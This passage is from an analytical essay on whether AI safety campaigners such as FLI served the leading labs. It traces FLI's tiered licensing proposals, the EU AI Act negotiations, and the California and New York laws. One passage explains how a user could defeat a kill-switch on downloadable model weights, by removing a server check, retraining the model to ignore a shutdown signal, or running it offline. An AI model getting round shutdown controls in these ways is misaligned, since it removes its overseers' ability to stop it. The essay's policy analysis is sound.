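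The liability proposal would have been even harder on open developers. FLI wanted developers of any system above ASL-1 to be liable for harm to which their models "or derivatives contribute", directly or indirectly, including through open-sourcing. Closed developers would have faced the same rule, which also covered stolen or leaked weights, but they can at least police their users. Meta would have been liable for harm a stranger caused with a modified copy it had never seen, and a start-up that published a small model would have faced the same risk without Meta's money.

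LeCun had not named a rule that would drive open-source AI out of existence. This one, which had no compute threshold, might have come close to doing so for useful language models.

### A kill-switch for downloadable weights

For the top tier, FLI asked for a "non-removable" kill-switch with which the authorities could safely shut down a system "and any copies". It did not propose a ban on open release, but this requirement would have the same effect for a model that anyone can download.

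A model's weights do nothing until a separate program runs them. If the developer puts the off switch in that program, for example by making it check with a government server before it starts, a user can delete the check or write another program. If the developer instead tries to train the model to stop when it receives a secret signal, a user can retrain it to ignore the signal or run it on a computer with no outside connection. Building the switch into the chips might work, but the authorities would then need control over every machine capable of running the model, which no developer can guarantee.

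A few months later, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FLI Response to NIST* (2024), a submission to the American standards agency, that it is "relatively trivial" to strip the safeguards from a model with published weights by training it further. The institute also argued that a developer should be treated as having distributed a defective product if users can easily get around the product's safeguards. If both claims are right, nearly every powerful open-weight model is a defective product.

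The top tier, ASL-4, would in practice have been a moratorium on the most powerful AI for closed developers as well as open ones, at least for a long time. Besides the kill-switch, FLI wanted a formal proof that the model was controllable, secure against attackers and aligned with human values. Nobody in 2023 knew how to prove these things about a large neural network, or even how to define "aligned with human values" precisely enough for a proof. The kill-switch would also fail if someone stole a copy of a closed model.

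### Against the labs and against open weights

That moratorium is the best evidence against the idea that FLI was acting for the leading AI companies. Tegmark told the Senate that nobody should get a licence to develop superintelligence, which he said was those companies' stated goal. Until governments set up the international agency, FLI wanted any ASL-4 system to need approval from the UN Security Council, where China or Russia could have vetoed an American company's next model.

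Alongside the policy, FLI published a scorecard that marked 17 proposals against 12 criteria, including outside audits, liability and a burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's voluntary policy met five, fewer than the Chinese government's rules, which met seven. FLI objected that Anthropic would let development continue as long as companies themselves considered it safe. The scores depend on criteria that FLI chose, and FLI gave its own policy 11 out of 12.

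FLI's 12 criteria included one against exempting open-source models and another against exempting the military. Three proposals failed the open-source criterion: Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, computer scientist Richard Sutton's vision of AI succeeding humanity, and a French plan to revise the AI Act.

If LeCun meant that the scientists' campaign served the plans of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, FLI's proposals are a good answer, because they would have stopped those plans. But the proposals support his accusation if he meant that the campaign would lead governments to restrict open-source AI. FLI did write that it did not object to AI systems of the kind already in commercial use, "be they for-profit or open-source". But its lowest tier, the only one free of duties, was for systems no more dangerous than a 2018 language model, and hardly anyone in 2023 wanted to build a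 business on such a system.

Congress could also have enacted only part of what FLI asked for. It could have adopted the licences, which Altman wanted too, without the pause or the Security Council, and nothing in FLI's proposals could have prevented that.

### From licences to a prohibition

FLI's best-known demand since then, its Statement on Superintelligence from autumn 2025, is broader and simpler. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. FLI's website lists more than 134,000 signatures. The prohibition would apply equally to open and closed developers, and would not cover weaker systems of either kind.

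Tegmark defended it that winter in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The debate appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball objected that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover useful systems. Tegmark replied that the law needed no definition. As with a new medicine, the company would measure its system's harms and benefits, and independent experts would decide whether the balance was acceptable. When Ball pointed out that aviation regulators do not demand proof that an aeroplane will never crash, Tegmark agreed and asked only for figures, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. That request is closer to the requirement for ASL-3 in his institute's 2023 policy than to the formal proof the institute had wanted for ASL-4.

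Tegmark supported the comparison with the example of thalidomide, but he got the facts wrong. He told Ball that the drug had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The American regulator refused to approve it for sale, and nearly all of the roughly 10,000 children it harmed lived in other countries. What happened supports his case for such a regulator better than his own version does.

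LeCun would have welcomed Ball's other objection, that a ban on superintelligence might create a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel". Ball argued that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe, and that under a ban only an officially approved group could do so. Tegmark answered the charge of favouring big business by calling it "corporate welfare" to exempt AI companies from the safety rules that every other industry has to follow. That does not address Ball's objection, because an approved research group could hold a dangerous amount of power even if no company profited from it.

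FLI shares the fear of concentrated power. In March 2026 it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which warns that replacing people with machines in more and more roles will concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. It also kept asking for binding rules. In June 2026 its president called a White House executive order on AI "an important step in the right direction" but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". Five days later, after Anthropic had warned about AI that improves itself and said it was considering a pause, FLI declared that the world was "approaching a runaway to superintelligence", the kind of runaway Good had described in 1965.

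## Did the safety campaign serve the leading companies?

In his charge of regulatory capture, LeCun said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were unintentionally helping OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That charge is easy to confuse with two other claims. A harsher critic could say that the campaigners were working for those companies. LeCun also predicted that the laws they wanted would drive out open-weight models, which could happen no matter who asked for the laws.

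In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how sincere people can serve an interest they do not share. Baptists lobbied for American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures shut down their competitors. The two groups did not have to meet, nor did the Baptists have to be hypocrites. When Yandle went to work in Washington in 1976, he expected industry to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but he found that some firms were afraid he would succeed.

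The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI in June 2023. He said the Baptists were people who feared AI, and the bootleggers were executives who wanted regulation to protect them from start-ups and open source. Andreessen had interests of his own, as a director of Meta and an investor in AI start-ups.

Yandle's theory does not establish whether a law is good, since Sunday closing may reduce drunkenness even if it enriches criminals. The theory also applies only if the bootleggers want the law. An executive who shares a campaigner's fears in public but lobbies against the campaigner's bill in private is not a bootlegger, so the best evidence is what the companies asked for once legislators were considering a specific bill.

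### Money on both sides

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not depend on AI companies for money. Its *Finances* page rules out donations from large technology companies and from anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. That is its current policy, so FLI's accounts for 2023, the year of the quarrel, are better evidence. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, gives FLI's income that year as $624,714. FLI met the rest of its costs mostly from a gift of cryptocurrency that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made in 2021, when it was worth $665.8 million.

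Buterin does not seem to have controlled FLI either. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, he said in 2026 that he was no longer closely aligned with it, and objected to its turn towards cultural and political advocacy. He had expected FLI to cash in at most $25 million of his tokens, but it raised about $500 million.

The campaign's closest financial link to the labs is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI and one of FLI's five directors. He invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board, and he later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. In a spring 2023 interview with Semafor, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", though he had worried even then that a new company would speed up the race. He was also disappointed that Anthropic had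 not signed the pause letter.

Tallinn's shares in Anthropic meant he stood to gain from rules that favoured the company, but they are a poor explanation for his politics. He wanted a cap on the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to catch up with OpenAI, as it was trying to do in 2023.

Musk's conflict of interest was more serious. He had paid for FLI's first grant programme, and he signed the pause letter in March 2023. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* dates the registration of his AI company to 9 March, about two weeks before the letter came out. He had also bought thousands of processors, according to a report cited in RTHK's *Musk setting up AI company in Nevada* (2023). A six-month halt to work on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have given a newcomer time to catch up. That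 is a good reason to distrust Musk's signature, but the halt would have helped him as a challenger and hurt the companies LeCun accused.

LeCun also had an interest, as a senior employee of Meta. Any restriction on publishing weights would have hurt Meta more than its rivals. Meta could profit from Llama without selling it, because a free model makes it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge for theirs.

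### The fight over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act tested these interests within a month of the quarrel. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place binding duties on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. About 150 business leaders and researchers then warned in an open letter that the duties would damage European competitiveness. LeCun signed the letter, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News.

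Cédric O, one of the letter's three organisers, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. At the time of the letter he was an adviser to Mistral, a Paris start-up that published its models' weights, and Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) lists him among the company's major shareholders.

In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to regulate themselves, with stricter laws only for high-risk applications. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under their plan the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

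Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, defended this approach in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. He compared a foundation model to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware; governments ban the malware but not the language. LeCun shared Mistral's position on X with the summary "regulate products, don't regulate technology" (archived on Hugging Face).

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigned for the binding rules. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) argued that OpenAI's models are already products because the company charges for access to them. It added that a small firm building an application cannot correct flaws in training data it has never seen, a worry also raised by an association speaking for 45,000 smaller digital companies. Bengio, Hinton and Gary Marcus signed letters supporting the rules. One of them, quoted in The Innovator's *The EU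 AI Act's Endgame*, estimated that the rules would apply to fewer than 20 developers worldwide.

OpenAI and Google lobbied against the campaigners' position at this stage, when supporting it would have made sense if they wanted to use the campaign to capture the law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* cites documents that the group obtained through freedom of information requests, in which Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier of rules for advanced models. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted the law to address "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had earlier made the same argument. The companies LeCun suspected of regulatory capture were drawing his own distinction between products and research. His employer, Meta, sent governments a 134-page table of suggested rewordings.

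Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against business lobbying, and its commentary is hostile throughout, but the companies wrote those position papers themselves. The group also argues that talk of existential risk helped large technology firms by getting them meetings with politicians and drawing attention away from present harms. In its view, the companies used the fear of AI to delay regulation, whereas LeCun thought they were using it to get regulation passed.

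Tegmark and LeCun were arguing on X about the Act on 26 November when O joined in. Tegmark told O that former officeholders "should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio", Meyer reported the next day. LeCun defended O. Marcus named Tegmark the winner. He was a partisan judge, although he sided with LeCun against Hinton in a parallel argument about whether neural networks understand anything.

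Tegmark had grounds for the complaint. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the French transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government or owning shares in technology companies, and his stake in Mistral had reportedly earned him €23 million. As a minister in 2022, O had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". But Tegmark was now answering a policy argument by naming who would profit from it, as LeCun had done in October. Even if O was wrong to lobby, he could have been right that the rules would hurt Mistral.

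### What the Act did to open models

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to supply technical documentation and a summary of the model's training data. Developers of models that posed "systemic risks" would also have to test them against attack and secure them. Fully open models faced lighter requirements, as Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*.

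A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) estimated that only GPT-4, and perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others, had crossed the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold for the stricter tier. The heaviest duties therefore fell first on two of the companies LeCun had accused, while the developers he wanted to protect had the fewest obligations. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models in the stricter tier, which Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model reached in 2024. The duties in that tier are mostly tests and reports that a developer can complete before publishing the weights. LeCun still disliked them and complained that legislators had added the rules on foundation models late. Marcus (2023) replied in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* that proposals to cover such models dated from May 2022.

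Europeans did lose access to some open models. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence for those that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, but its main dispute with regulators that year was over training on Europeans' posts, which falls under privacy law older than the AI Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral, the German start-up Aleph Alpha and the large American companies had "captured the policy-making process". Firms can capture regulation by winning exemptions as well as by burdening their rivals, and in Brussels the exemptions are better documented. Mistral had argued that it was defending European independence, but the partnership with Microsoft it announced in February 2024 weakened that argument.

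### American state laws

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 came closer to what FLI wanted. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and they could have been taken to court if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed.

FLI and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, and Meta objected partly because of the threat to open release. Anthropic held back its support and asked for amendments. The bill's author accepted several of them, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

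Legislators had also limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, to address the problem of requiring a kill switch for downloaded weights. A company that published weights would still have been responsible for some versions modified by others, so Meta's worry was reasonable. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a milder bill than SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead, and trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed the bill. Meta also set up a political committee to support Californian candidates who favoured light regulation.

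New York's RAISE Act divided the companies in a similar way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised an early draft because its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after cutting it back to be closer to California's, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm were funding a political committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had sponsored the law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

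The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Neither law requires developers to get a licence or stops them from publishing model weights.

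The revenue threshold reverses the usual mechanism of capture. In Stigler's account, a big company welcomes a cost that its small competitors cannot bear, but here small competitors are exempt. Anthropic gained a modest advantage. It had already published a safety framework voluntarily, so SB 53 required little more of it and obliged OpenAI, Google and Meta to keep up. Anthropic is the only one of the three accused companies that fits Yandle's description of a bootlegger at all, and its advantage was over other large companies.

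### Open-weight models since 2023

Developers are still publishing the weights of large models. Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it offers as an American alternative to the Chinese models that lead the field. Ergo scored 65% on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 85%, according to The Rundown AI (*Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026).

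This shows that safety laws have not shut open models out, but it does not refute LeCun's prediction. He had said that governments would regulate open source out of existence if the scientists' campaigns succeeded, and the campaigns failed to get the strongest proposals adopted. No legislature adopted FLI's proposals to require licences or to make developers liable for everything that strangers do with their models. LeCun, Meta and Mistral were partly responsible for that.

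Meta, the leading American advocate of open weights, became somewhat less enthusiastic about them without any law forcing it to. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". LeCun had hoped to persuade Meta's leaders to help build an open model jointly with other countries, but he told a United Nations audience in June 2026 that the idea "didn't quite fly".

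He is now trying it without them, through Project Tapestry. Each partner trains a shared model on its own computers and data, then sends the others only the updated parameters, so a country can contribute its archives without handing them over. If this works, it will answer the objection that open-source users always depend on a rich company for the next base model. The project had held its first workshop only the month before.

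### The accusation since 2025

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to Clark's essay about his fears of AI by writing on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. His charge was more specific than LeCun's, since Anthropic had supported a state law, SB 53. Amodei answered that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which is a good reply to the complaint about start-ups.

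LeCun repeated his charge in November, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude for espionage. When Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought they were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. He did not show that the report was false, but Claude is a closed model, so the incident did little to show that closed AI is safer.

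Days later LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta. He co-founded AMI Labs, which works on AI that learns how the physical world behaves. His views on openness did not change. He gave a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, on 23 June according to Richardson (2026) in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. He warned again that a handful of companies in America and China would control what people learn. He also called the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapons "widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press.

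Hinton's departure from Google was evidence of his sincerity, and LeCun's departure from Meta deserves the same weight. LeCun exchanged one commercial interest for another, because AMI Labs will find investors more easily if they believe that language models are a dead end. At the VivaTech fair in Paris that month, he said that people who expect superintelligence from language models had been "hypnotized", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. But unlike Meta, AMI Labs does not need lenient rules on publishing language models.

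LeCun did not allege regulatory capture in the keynote, but Belshaw (2026) did when he posted the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, commenting that people probably exaggerate the dangers so that regulation will destroy open-source alternatives. LeCun sounded more confident than in 2023. He called the victory of open platforms "inevitable", because they are cheaper and more secure, and compared them to the open-source software that took over the internet's servers.

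LeCun also defended Anthropic's customers when the American government blocked foreigners from using the company's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June. He called the ban medieval and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). If Anthropic had been stoking fear to win protection from the state, the government had instead restricted its sales.

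The newest form of the accusation is a lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. That summer, Anthropic had argued that it should be possible to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI for a time, as Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. According to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

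The subscribers allege that the companies formed a cartel and agreed to hold back their own products, whereas LeCun accused the companies of using the state to hold back other people's. The two accusations are hard to reconcile, because a slowdown that bound only the four defendants would give Mistral, Amazon and the Chinese developers time to catch up. FLI's original request carried a similar legal risk. The pause letter asked all the labs to stop together, and if they had agreed to do so without a government order, they would have risked a claim of this kind in 2023.
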